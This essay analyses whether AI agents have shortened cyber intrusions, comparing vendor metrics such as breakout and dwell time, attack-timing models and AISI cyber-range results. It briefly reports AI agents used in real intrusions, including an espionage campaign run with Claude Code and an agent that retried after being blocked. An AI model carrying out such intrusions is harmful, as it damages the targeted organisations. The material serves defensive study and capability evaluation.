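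Barracuda's *Dwell time declining* (2024) argues that attackers sped up because defenders had improved, so intruders who might once have explored the whole network and collected the highest access levels now take what they can before they are removed. Sophos also attributes the decline to both sides, and adds that the pressure to act before defenders respond may make attackers easier to detect. Hurley (2022), in *Dwell time dips down, but hasty hackers still have the upper hand*, had already interpreted the fall to 21 days as a sign that attackers and defenders were both working faster.

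Better detection can even raise the median dwell time. Mandiant attributed the longer dwell time in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2017 to national police forces warning more victims, according to the South African news site ITWeb. The police had uncovered long-running intrusions, each of which added a long dwell time to the data. Without the police work, those intrusions would have continued uncounted and the median would have been lower.

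### What dwell time says about the early steps

Dwell time sets an upper limit on how long an intruder took to gain administrator rights, if they gained them before the victim noticed. In 2025 the median dwell time was five days for ransomware cases that the attackers announced, so in about half of those cases the whole attack, including any privilege escalation, took five days or less.

However, the limit is usually far too high to be useful. IKANOW, a security analytics company, cites Mandiant's report on 2015, which found that Mandiant's red team obtained a domain administrator's credentials within three days of getting in, on average. Those credentials give control over a company's whole Windows network. The median dwell time that year was 146 days. If real intruders worked at a similar pace, the early steps took about 2% of a typical intrusion. The proportions are similar now. Kutscher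 writes that ransomware operators frequently seized administrative control within hours in 2025, when the median dwell time for ransomware was nine days.

Intruders are often noticed because of something they do late in the attack. In Sophos's data, attackers copied files out a little over three days after the attack began and were detected less than two hours later. An intruder who gained administrator rights sooner but still stole files about three days into the attack would probably have much the same dwell time.

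Any effect of speed should be easiest to see in cases that attackers announce, because the attacker decides when the victim finds out. If AI agents had made whole attacks much faster by 2025, the median dwell time in these cases should have fallen, but it rose from five days to seven. In Kutscher's figures, the share of ransomware intrusions that victims learned of within a week also fell, from 56.5% in 2024 to 48.1% in 2025, although he writes that ransomware operators have "collapsed the year-over-year dwell times".

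That is only weak evidence against faster early steps, because attackers also choose when to strike. Sophos found that attackers released 88% of ransomware outside the victim's business hours. A gang that gains administrator rights on Tuesday afternoon may wait until Friday night to encrypt files. If an agent got the same rights on Tuesday morning, the gang would save several hours but the encryption would still start on Friday night.

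## How long does it take to get from a foothold to elevated privileges?

No security firm regularly publishes the time from foothold to elevated privileges. Four similar published measures start when the intruder gets in, or close to it, but end at other events. CrowdStrike measures the time until the intruder moves to a second machine, and Mandiant measures the time until the hand-off between criminal groups. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) gives the time until data is stolen. Sophos measures the time until the first attempt on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on a company's Windows network.

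| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Statistic | Cases covered | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time (CrowdStrike) | Initial access | Move to another system | Average | Criminal intrusions, 2025 | 29 minutes |
| Hand-off time (Mandiant) | First trace of the first group | First trace of the second group | Median | Intrusions shared between groups, 9% of Mandiant's 2025 incidents | 22 seconds |
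| Time to data theft (Palo Alto Networks) | Initial access | Data leaves the network | Fastest quarter | Over 750 incidents, October 2024 to September 2025 | 72 minutes |
| Time to Active Directory (Sophos) | Access to the network | First attempt on Active Directory | Median | 661 cases, November 2024 to October 2025, mostly smaller organisations | 3.4 hours |

These values don't form a single timeline. For example, data theft appears to come before the attempt on Active Directory only because the data theft figure describes the fastest quarter of intrusions, while the Active Directory figure is a median.

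### Breakout time

CrowdStrike has published breakout times since 2018. Its *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) lists the intruder's steps in that time: exploring the network, escalating privileges, stealing credentials and finally moving to another system. An intruder who works in that order gets from foothold to elevated privileges in less than the breakout time.

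| Year | Intruders | Average breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | All | 1 hour 58 minutes |
| 2018 | All | 4 hours 37 minutes |
| 2018 | Criminals only | 9 hours 42 minutes |
| 2024 | Criminals only | About 48 minutes |
| 2025 | Criminals only | 29 minutes |

The 2018 averages come from *You have around 20 minutes to contain a Russian APT attack*, a news report on CrowdStrike's ranking. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled attacker who usually works for a state.) The 2024 figure follows from the 2025 figure.

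CrowdStrike calls the latest change a 65% increase in speed, which is easy to misread as 65% less time. A driver who speeds up from 100 to 165 kilometres an hour covers 100 kilometres in about 36 minutes instead of 60, a saving of 39%. In the same way,

time in 2025 = time in 2024 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 0.61 × time in 2024,

so criminals took about 40% less time to break out than the year before. Multiplying 29 minutes by 1.65 gives the 48 minutes for 2024. A reader who took the 65% as a cut in time would get 83 minutes for 2024, and would think criminals had saved 54 minutes when they had saved 19.

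Most of the fall in criminals' average breakout time came before 2025. The average fell by a factor of about 12 between 2018 and 2024, then by a factor of 1.65 in 2025, which made it about 20 times shorter than in 2018. AI agents can hardly explain the fall up to 2024, although chatbots may have helped some criminals towards the end of that period. The 2018 and 2024 averages don't show how the fall was spread over the years between, so the drop in 2025 could still have been unusually fast for a single year.

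The average can also change a lot in a year for other reasons. For all intruders together, it more than doubled between 2017 and 2018, more likely because the mix of intrusions changed than because intruders became half as fast. The 2025 figure covers only criminals, so changes in the mix should affect it less, but criminal groups also differ in speed.

Faster defenders can also lower the average breakout time. In 2019 CrowdStrike calculated its averages only from intrusions in which it had detected lateral movement, so they left out intruders whom defenders removed before they moved laterally. Suppose five intruders would need 10, 20, 40, 90 and 240 minutes to break out, an average of 80. If defenders start removing every intruder after an hour, only the first three break out and the average drops to 23 minutes, even though no intruder has become faster.

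Intruders may also start from a better position than they used to. CrowdStrike reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, with intruders using valid credentials and approved connections instead. Someone who logs in with an account that already works on several machines can move to a second one almost immediately.

The fastest intruder of 2025 broke out in 27 seconds. That left almost no time for a person to read a result and decide what to do next, so the intruder had probably prepared the move, perhaps with a script. An AI agent might also be that quick, but CrowdStrike doesn't say in its announcement whether this intruder used one. CrowdStrike also reports 89% more attacks by adversaries who use AI, but doesn't give their breakout time.

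### Hand-off time

Mandiant's median of 22 seconds, the most dramatic of the four figures, is the least relevant to privilege escalation. It describes intrusions in which one group gets in and another carries out the rest of the attack. These made up 9% of Mandiant's incidents in 2025, up from 4% in 2022.

The hand-off time runs from the first trace of the first group, even if that is only the arrival of malware, to the first trace of the second group. Neither event requires a person to be actively controlling the intrusion. If the first group's malware automatically installs the second group's backdoor, the hand-off is complete, even if the second group doesn't use the backdoor until the next day.

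Much of the time saved between 2022 and 2025 had probably been spent waiting for a buyer. In the older arrangement that Kutscher describes, the first group breaks into many networks and then advertises the access on criminal forums, with details such as the victim's industry and revenue. In another arrangement, the second group advertises for access, typically offering 20 to 50% of the profits, so the first group has a customer before it breaks in. When two groups are regular partners, the hand-off generally takes less than 30 seconds. Kutscher thinks the shorter times may mean that more criminals now arrange the deal in advance.

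The drop from more than eight hours to 22 seconds is more than 1,300-fold. It did not require AI agents, or intruders to work any faster inside a network.

A change in the mix of cases can shift this median, as it can with dwell time, but much more suddenly. Suppose that in five of eleven intrusions the first group automatically installs the second group's tools within 20 seconds, and in the other six it sells the access after more than eight hours. The median is over eight hours. If one of those six switches to automatic installation, the median drops to 20 seconds or less.

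One of Mandiant's cases from 2025 shows how much work may remain after the hand-off. A visit to a compromised website put the first group's downloader on a computer. About 70 minutes later, the downloader installed the second group's tool, which counts as the hand-off. The second group started working in the network about 45 minutes after that. It set up connections and explored before stealing passwords and moving to other machines. The time from foothold to elevated privileges was therefore probably more than 1 hour 55 minutes.

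### Time to data theft

Palo Alto Networks writes that attackers needed 72 minutes to get from initial access to data theft "in the fastest cases we investigated", four times faster than the year before. It doesn't define "fastest" there, but KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) and SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (2026) both say the figure describes the fastest 25% of intrusions. KBI.Media gives the previous year's figure as 285 minutes.

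The figure probably means that a quarter of the intrusions took 72 minutes or less. It could also be an average within that quarter, but either way the other three-quarters were slower. Some press reports leave this out. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* (2026) presents the 72 minutes simply as the time attackers needed to take data. It also calls this the time to "breach systems", although the measurement starts only once the attackers are inside.

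The fastest quarter of cases may be much faster than the rest. The time to data theft in Sophos's cases was a little over three days, about 66 times the 72 minutes for the fastest quarter. The two firms have different customers, but the choice of statistic probably explains much of the gap.

The time to data theft doesn't always set an upper limit on the time to elevated privileges, because many thieves don't need higher rights to steal data. In the first half of 2025, according to Kutscher, one group telephoned employees and talked them into giving up credentials and approving a fake version of a legitimate online application, which gave the group access to the company's data. The group didn't need to become an administrator or move between computers, so its time to data theft doesn't indicate how quickly it could have escalated.

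Such cases could also explain the fall from 285 minutes without AI playing a part. Weaknesses in how organisations manage logins and access played a material part in nearly 90% of Palo Alto Networks' investigations, and attackers used third-party online applications in 23% of incidents. Extortion through encryption fell by 15% in a year as more attackers went straight to taking data, which the company describes as faster. If a larger share of intruders now take data without the slower steps, the fastest quarter will take less time even if each step takes as long as before.

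Palo Alto Networks nevertheless attributes the change to AI, which it says attackers use in reconnaissance, phishing, scripting and carrying out attacks. AI could well save time in all of those, but reconnaissance and phishing mostly happen before the attacker gets in, which is when the measured time begins. An attacker who uses a chatbot to write a convincing email in five minutes instead of an hour finishes the whole attack sooner, but still takes the same 72 minutes to go from getting in to taking the data.

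Later in the year, the company's own specialists were more cautious about what attackers can now do in Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks* (2026). Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, says his team hasn't observed a meaningful shift in capabilities from AI-enabled attacks. His colleague Richard Emerson describes ransomware in which an agent managed several stages of an extortion operation and shortened it considerably. These views are compatible, because attackers can do the same things faster, and a few much faster cases don't necessarily change what investigators usually see.

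### Time to Active Directory

Sophos's measure comes closest of the four to timing privilege escalation. An intruder who controls Active Directory can create accounts, change permissions and log in almost anywhere on the company's Windows network. In the accounting office example, that control would come at 15:00, when the intruder became administrator of the whole network.

Sophos found that intruders made their first attempt on Active Directory a median of 3.4 hours after getting in, and it says they had sped up by 70% in a year. SecurityBrief UK gives the previous median as 11 hours. Going from 11 hours to 3.4 is a 69% cut in time, so Sophos's percentage is a reduction in time, while CrowdStrike's is an increase in speed. By CrowdStrike's measure, the intruders in Sophos's data became about 220% faster, or more than three times as fast, compared with 65% faster for those in CrowdStrike's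 data.

Sophos's time to Active Directory ends at an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. This is unclear in Sophos's press release, published in Al Bawaba's *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026), which says that attackers take 3.4 hours "to get to the AD server". The difference matters in a case from Mandiant's report, in which a second group of criminals got into an organisation still recovering from ransomware. They moved to other machines and created new accounts, but the security team, already on alert, intercepted them when they tried to get credentials and information about the Windows domain. The team dealt with the intrusion within two hours. Sophos's method might well give this group a time to Active Directory, although the group apparently never gained control of the network.

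Sophos's figures allow a rough estimate of how long domain-wide control takes. In a typical takeover through Active Directory, intruders would gain it between 3.4 hours and a little over three days after the first foothold, because they can't have control before they first try for it and usually have it before they copy data out. The two figures may come from different subsets of the 661 cases. Intruders could also gain administrator rights on the first machine much earlier than 3.4 hours.

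Criminals in CrowdStrike's data reached a second machine after 29 minutes on average, far sooner than the intruders in Sophos's data tried to get into Active Directory. Differences between the two companies' customers may explain part of the gap. But the gap also suggests that intruders often move to another machine well before they try to take over the network. If so, a shorter breakout time doesn't necessarily mean that they get domain-wide control sooner.

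The fall from 11 hours to 3.4 is the best published sign that intruders have become faster at getting from a foothold to elevated privileges, but it isn't evidence that AI agents are the reason. Sophos's responders confirmed only one use of generative AI by an attacker in all their cases, a deepfake video sent over social media, which the target reported before it led to an intrusion. Sophos acknowledges that AI use is often nearly impossible to prove, so there may have been more. Still, it concluded that attackers mostly used the same tools and methods as in earlier years.

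Some of the fall may come from a change in the mix of cases. The latest data include investigations by Secureworks, which Sophos bought in February 2025. Stolen or guessed passwords and other identity problems were the root cause in 67% of cases, a share that has grown for several years. Intruders who start with a working login can presumably try Active Directory sooner.

The time between the first attempt on Active Directory and detection rose by 16%, so part of the time intruders had saved became extra time to act before they were detected, as in the faster version of the accounting-office intrusion.

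### Fast intrusions before AI agents

CrowdStrike's 2019 ranking, which covers intrusions in 2018, gives the clearest picture of how fast human attackers were without agents. Russian state hackers were fastest, with an average breakout time of 18 minutes and 49 seconds. North Korean groups averaged 2 hours 20 minutes, Chinese groups 4 hours and Iranian groups 5 hours 9 minutes, while criminals were slowest.

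The Russian average is about ten minutes shorter than the criminal average for 2025. Some hackers already had breakout times under 29 minutes seven years before CrowdStrike credited AI with cutting breakout times to that level.

Two descriptions of the ranking differ on whether privilege escalation ends the breakout time. WaterISAC's *Russian Hackers Go from Foothold to Full-on Breach in 19 Minutes* (2019), a notice from a security information-sharing centre for water utilities, says that breakout time ended when hackers either moved to other machines or escalated their privileges. On that definition, no one could gain elevated privileges before breakout time ended, so 19 minutes would be a minimum for the Russian groups' average time to elevated privileges. CrowdStrike's own post counts escalation among the steps that happen before breakout time ends, which makes breakout time a maximum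 for intruders who escalate first. CrowdStrike's definition is the safer one to use.

The ranking has other weaknesses. CrowdStrike detected more than 30,000 attempted breaches in 2018, but the averages include only those in which the intruder moved to another system and CrowdStrike could tell who was responsible. Its post doesn't give the number of cases behind each average. CrowdStrike acknowledges in Dark Reading's *Russia* that researchers with other data might get different times, and in its own post that breakout is much quicker in badly defended networks. Russian groups would therefore look more skilled than they were if they had happened to attack weaker networks than Chinese groups did.

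In 2019 CrowdStrike treated breakout time as a measure of skill, arguing that anyone with money can buy a good exploit, whereas a short breakout time shows how skilled the attacker's operators are. In 2026 it presented a short breakout time as a result of AI. Either could be true of a particular intrusion, but it's impossible to tell from the time alone whether the intrusion was the work of a very good hacker, an average one with an agent, or a script that happened to fit the network.

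Defenders were also planning for intrusions that took minutes. In 2019, CrowdStrike advised them to detect an intruder within one minute, investigate within ten and remove the intruder within an hour. It warned that an hour could be too long against Russian state groups.

CrowdStrike didn't publish the share of intrusions that took minutes, but an average limits how many could have been slow. If a third of the Russian intrusions had taken an hour or longer, the average would have been at least 20 minutes, even if the rest had taken no time at all. The actual average was 18 minutes and 49 seconds, so at least two-thirds took less than an hour, provided that CrowdStrike averaged over intrusions and not over groups. By the same calculation, the 29-minute average for criminals in 2025 means that at least just over half of their intrusions took less than an hour. Both true shares are probably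 higher.

The 2018 average for criminals, 9 hours 42 minutes, doesn't show how fast a typical intrusion was. Nine intrusions of ten minutes each and one of about four days would give the same average. CrowdStrike noted at the time that some criminal groups were much faster than their category's average. Intrusions that took minutes may therefore have been rare among criminals before AI agents, or they may have been common and hidden by a few very slow ones. If they were common, much of the fall in the average since then could come from the slowest intruders getting faster or dropping out of the data, with little change in how fast a typical criminal works.

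## Which steps could an agent shorten, and which would it leave alone?

An average such as CrowdStrike's 29 minutes doesn't separate the time intruders spend working from the time they spend waiting. The work consists of running tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The waiting may be for the intruder's working day to start, for another gang to take over, or for an employee to approve a login. An AI agent can read and decide much faster than a person, but it would still have to wait for an employee who hasn't started work. How much time an agent saves between the first foothold and elevated privileges therefore depends on what the intruder would otherwise have been doing.

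### Work and waiting

None of the four published measures separates the time an intruder spends working from the time spent waiting, and the victim's logs often can't either. The logs may record when an intruder ran something, but not what the intruder did in between, so a forty-minute gap could mean careful reading or a break. Individual investigations give a rough idea of how intruders spend their time.

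Part of the time to elevated privileges passes before anyone uses the foothold. In the Mandiant case where a downloader installed a second group's tool, that group started working about 45 minutes after the hand-off. An agent or a simple script could have started at once, so this saving doesn't require AI.

Going from a foothold to higher rights usually takes more reading and deciding, because the intruder has to work out what the network contains and what to try next. Agents should help most with this step. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* reports that agents cut the time between steps by reading raw tool output and quickly acting on it. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, describes a CrowdStrike case in which an agent changed its approach 29 seconds after a healthcare organisation's defences blocked its first attempt. A person who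 had to look something up would have taken longer, though one who had expected the failure might have been as quick.

The longest waits can come after the intruder has gained elevated privileges. In 2023, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, investigated a break-in by a criminal group it calls ToyMaker. On the first day, ToyMaker explored the machine, created an administrator account on it and took stored credentials. It finished within a week and then did nothing for about three weeks. A ransomware gang called Cactus then logged in with the stolen credentials and, two to three days later, spread through the network.

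ToyMaker had elevated privileges on one machine within a day, but about four weeks passed before Cactus spread, and three of those weeks were spent waiting for the hand-off. An agent that did all the work instantly would have cut the total to about three weeks. Criminals who arrange the hand-off in advance avoid that wait without any AI.

### The overall speed-up

Let *p* be the share of the original time that the agent affects, and *s* how many times faster it does that share. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, so

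overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much faster a program will run if only part of it can use extra processors.

Suppose an intruder takes 10 hours to get from a foothold to administrator rights: 6 hours of reading and deciding, 1 hour of running tools and 3 hours of waiting. If an agent reads and decides 20 times faster, the 6 hours become 18 minutes. Running tools and waiting still take 4 hours, so the total is 4.3 hours. With *p* = 0.6 and *s* = 20, the formula gives 1 / (0.4 + 0.03), a speed-up of about 2.3.

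Making the agent even faster hardly helps. If it could read and decide instantly, the intrusion would still take 4 hours, a speed-up of 2.5. Removing waits can save more. If the person spent two of the three waiting hours asleep, an agent that works through the night would finish in 2.3 hours, a speed-up of 4.3.

But an agent can also add waiting time. In Unit 42's case, the human attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions. If the agent in the 10-hour example had to stop for such a decision and its operator took six hours to reply, the intrusion would take 10.3 hours, slightly longer than without the agent.

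The formula is also accurate only if the agent takes the same steps as the person. If the agent makes many more wrong guesses and needs five times as many steps, reading and deciding takes 1.5 hours, still much less than 6, but running the tools takes 5 hours instead of 1. With the 3 hours of waiting, the total is 9.5 hours, so nearly all of the time saved is lost. An agent that finds a shorter route would take less time than the formula gives.

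Neither *p* nor *s* has a good general value. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, concludes that the time AI saves depends on the complexity of the target, the attacker's skill and access to tools, and how realistic the setting is. For example, *p* may be close to one for a beginner who spends most of the day looking up error messages and close to zero for an expert with a script that fits the network. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that no comparable human-paced baseline exists, and without one nobody can calculate *s*.

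### Time-to-compromise models

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory tried to predict such times. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) defines time-to-compromise as the time an attacker needs to gain a given level of privilege on a given system component. If the attacker already has a foothold and the component is the next machine, this is almost the same as the time from foothold to elevated privileges.

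Their model has three cases. The attacker may already have a working exploit for one of the component's known flaws, which takes one working day on average to use. Otherwise the attacker has to find or write one, which takes 5.8 days for each flaw tried. If none of the known flaws is usable, the attacker has to wait for a new flaw or discover one. The expected time is

*T* = *t*₁*P*₁ + *t*₂(1 − *P*₁)(1 − *u*) + *t*₃*u*(1 − *P*₁),

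where *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are the average times in the three cases, *P*₁ is the probability that the attacker has an exploit ready, and *u* is the probability that the attacker can't use any of the known flaws.

The first probability depends on skill:

*P*₁ = 1 − e^(−*vm*/*k*).

Here *v* is the number of known flaws on the component, *m* is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and *k* is the number of flaws known anywhere (9,447 in the model's database). In the model, a beginner has 150 exploits and an expert has 450. For an expert facing a component with 19 known flaws, *P*₁ is about 0.6. The model's experts can eventually exploit any flaw, so *u* is zero, and the expected time is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8, or about 2.9 days.

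McQueen and colleagues applied the model to a small industrial control system before and after security improvements. Its weakest component had 19 known flaws before the improvements and 11 after. They also calculated the times for a component with no known flaws.

| Known flaws | Beginner | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13.2 days | 6.5 days | 2.9 days |
| 11 | 15.2 days | 7.6 days | 3.8 days |
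| None | 92.0 days | 45.9 days | 21.0 days |

In this model, skill can matter more than speed. An agent that gave a beginner the abilities of an expert would cut the time for the component with 19 flaws from 13.2 days to 2.9, even if it did no step faster than a human expert. A study that compared agents with skilled people would not show this benefit.

In the last row, the expert's 21 days consist of about 15.2 days waiting for a new flaw to turn up and 5.8 days getting an exploit for it. An agent that wrote the exploit instantly would still have to wait the 15.2 days, so it would be only 1.4 times as fast. It would have to find new flaws itself to do much better.

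The numbers are illustrations, and McQueen and colleagues say they didn't validate them. They chose the one-day average "somewhat arbitrarily". Their formula for *P*₁ assumes that exploits are spread evenly over flaws, which they acknowledge is not true. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* proposes a revised measure and discusses mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original.

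Two other assumptions matter more here. The model treats time as steady effort, so it leaves out time an attacker spends sleeping or waiting for a buyer. It also assumes the attacker gets in through a software flaw, so it doesn't cover the many intruders who log in with stolen credentials.

*Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) uses such times in the five-stage scheme mentioned earlier to find the attacker's quickest route. An agent that makes a slower route ten times faster reduces the attacker's minimum time only if that route becomes the quickest.

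### Google DeepMind's costly stages

A newer framework from Google DeepMind focuses on cost instead of time. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger of AI is that it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. They selected seven typical kinds of attack from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, looked for the costly stages, or bottlenecks, in each kind, and tested an AI model on tasks from those stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses an adapted version of their attack chain to explain how AI can support attackers at several steps.

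To check the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert studied two attacks and estimated the human-days and direct expenses that a Google expert of median skill, working without AI, would need for each phase of the kill chain. The researchers converted the human-days to dollars using a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it needed at least 10% of an attack's resources.

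| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |

Reconnaissance and weaponization together make up 55% of the cost of an average attack, and both come before the intruder gets in. If AI made them free, the attack would cost less than half as much, but the time from foothold to elevated privileges would stay the same.

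The figures don't show what privilege escalation costs, because the kill chain has no phase for it. Most of it should fall under actions on objectives, but the framework's list of techniques puts one form of it under delivery. The share of cost for actions on objectives also drops from 17.6% to 11% if SolarWinds, an unusually expensive attack, is excluded.

A share of the cost is also a poor estimate of *p*. Ten human-days may be ten people working for one day or one person working for ten. Waiting adds almost nothing to the cost, so ToyMaker's three idle weeks would hardly appear in such an estimate. The experts also read detailed descriptions of what the original attackers had done, so they may have underestimated the effort spent on failed attempts. And the 13 attacks were among the most damaging in recent history. An ordinary ransomware gang reuses its tools and presumably spends a smaller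 share of its effort on weaponization, which leaves a larger share for the steps after the break-in.

The framework includes time as one of its measures of cost and proposes comparing how long AI and people take to do the same task. That comparison is needed here, but Rodriguez and colleagues published success rates, not times, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early and now outdated model.

### One victim or many

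Rodriguez and colleagues use "throughput uplift" to mean an increase in both the scale and the speed of attacks. The time an attacker needs for one victim is the sum of all the steps and waits, so an hour saved on any of them shortens the attack by an hour. But scale, the number of victims per week, depends on the slowest stage.

*Constraint Migration* (Phetmanee, 2026) analyses an idealised series of stages, each of which can handle a certain number of cases in a given time. The whole series can handle only as many as its slowest stage, so improving any other stage does not raise the total. If two stages are tied for slowest, both have to improve before the total rises.

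Suppose a gang can break into 40 networks a week, gain administrator rights in 5 and sort through the stolen data from 8. It can then complete only 5 attacks a week. If agents help it break into 400 networks, it still completes 5. If they instead help it gain administrator rights in 100, it completes 8, because sorting the data is now the slowest stage. Phetmanee also proves that stages reserved for people limit how many attacks the gang can complete. If a person must sort the data, the gang can't complete more than 8 a week, however good its agents are.

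The gang can go from 5 networks to 100 by having its agents gain administrator rights 20 times faster, or by running 20 times as many agents at the old speed. The two are equivalent in Phetmanee's model, but only faster agents leave each victim less time to react.

An attacker can also use the time spent waiting on one intrusion to work on others. A person would soon lose track of thirty networks, but agents can keep separate notes on each. For agents, waiting therefore limits the number of victims much less than it limits the speed of any one intrusion.

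The attacker in the Argentine case broke into at least 15 healthcare organisations, according to CrowdStrike's account in Columbus. That number alone doesn't show whether each intrusion was fast. It also doesn't show that agents increased the scale, since criminals without AI also attack many organisations.

Factors that have little to do with computing may limit the scale of attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-supported attacks for the research organisation SaferAI. Each combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the factor that AI changed most. Murray and colleagues reason that more attacks would attract the police and require more infrastructure.

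Most of these estimates came from language models simulating experts, and they concern the AI of October 2025, so they are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Privilege escalation was one of the five ATT&CK tactics that contributed most to AI's effect on attack success. But the attack-stage models have no variable for time within an attack, so an agent that gained the same privileges sooner would change their results only if it also succeeded more often or attacked more victims.

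### Are spies slow by choice?

Some intruders don't want to be faster. A spy who hopes to read a ministry's email for years gains little by saving six hours on the first day, and hurrying may set off an alarm.

An agent saves little time if a group deliberately spreads out its early steps. Suppose a group takes ten steps to gain administrator rights, with six hours of work in total and a one-day pause after each step except the last, for a total of 222 hours. An agent that does the work 20 times faster but keeps the pauses needs 216.3 hours, a saving of less than 3%.

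However, intruders who stay for a long time can still take the early steps quickly. In CrowdStrike's ranking for 2018, Russian state groups were the fastest to reach a second machine and criminals the slowest. A spy with access to only one machine can lose that access when the owner replaces the machine or a technician cleans it, so it makes sense to hurry at first and be patient later.

The Chinese groups' four-hour average fits the objection better, but caution is not the only possible explanation. A commentary published by the Council on Foreign Relations called China "relatively, even embarrassingly slow", which treats the four hours as a lack of ability. If that is right, these groups could have benefited from faster tools. We can't tell from the average alone which explanation is correct.

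Spies may also look slower than they are if analysts often treat speed as a sign of crime and so wrongly count some fast spies as criminals. Talos gave ToyMaker's relatively short stay as one reason for thinking that the group was not spying, though it had better reasons, such as the hand-off to a ransomware gang.

Murray and colleagues' espionage scenario somewhat supports the objection. All four factors were lower with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. The simulated experts predicted that the tools would hinder operators who were already very skilled. But part of the decrease is an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

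Since then at least one espionage group has used agents. GTG-1002, the group behind the Claude Code campaign, targeted technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, among others. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the roughly thirty attempts succeeded. The number of targets suggests that the group used agents at least partly for scale. A patient group can benefit from scale without moving faster, because its agents can wait in thirty networks as easily as in one.

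## What do controlled tests show about agents' speed across stages?

In a controlled test, researchers choose the network and the starting point, so the habits of spies and criminals don't affect the result. Since 2024 several groups have had AI agents attempt whole intrusions, mostly on practice networks, and agents now finish some that no model could finish at the start of 2026. But researchers have mainly published how far the agents got and what the runs cost. They rarely report elapsed times, and none has published the time from foothold to elevated privileges.

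### Steps completed on The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has the longest series of results. The 32-step intrusion mentioned earlier takes place on AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and the steps follow in sequence, so any privilege escalation happens during the test.

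AISI limits how many tokens (words and word fragments) a model can use in each run. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, it compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The table combines some of those results with averages from Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, and Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, and with later results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

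| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 10 million tokens | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 10 million tokens | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 100 million tokens | 15.6 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The most recent models in the earlier comparison had averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

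An agent that completes more steps isn't necessarily faster. Suppose one agent gains administrator rights at step 8 after 20 minutes and then gets stuck at step 11, while another takes three hours to reach step 8 but finishes all 32 steps. The second agent scores much higher, but the first leaves a defender much less time to react before it gains administrator rights.

An agent that completes more steps can also take longer. AISI found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. If a model produces tokens at a steady rate, using ten times as many takes ten times as long.

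The steps also differ in length. The best run by Claude Opus 4.6 covered 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimates that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for all 32 (43%). By that estimate, an expert would average about 16 minutes per step on the first 22 steps and 48 minutes per step on the last ten.

### Estimated human times

The 14 hours is an estimate of how long an expert would take, and AISI later estimated roughly 20 hours for the same range. An agent that finished in ten hours would be 1.4 times as fast as an expert by the first estimate and twice as fast by the second. Both estimates are also for an expert who completes the range. Real experts sometimes get stuck or give up, and only real attempts would show how often.

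AISI has timed experts on over a third of the tasks in a collection of smaller, self-contained tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It uses these times to calculate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability, which means it would succeed at about four in five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

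In February 2026 AISI estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the newest models then beat that trend. A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, so it can double even if the model works no faster.

Bowley used the 14-hour estimate to argue that an experienced person would be cheaper and more reliable than Mythos Preview, and at least as fast. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs, so an attacker would need about 3.3 runs on average for one success. Bowley estimated that this would cost $2,900 to $3,500, compared with $1,750 to $2,625 for a human expert.

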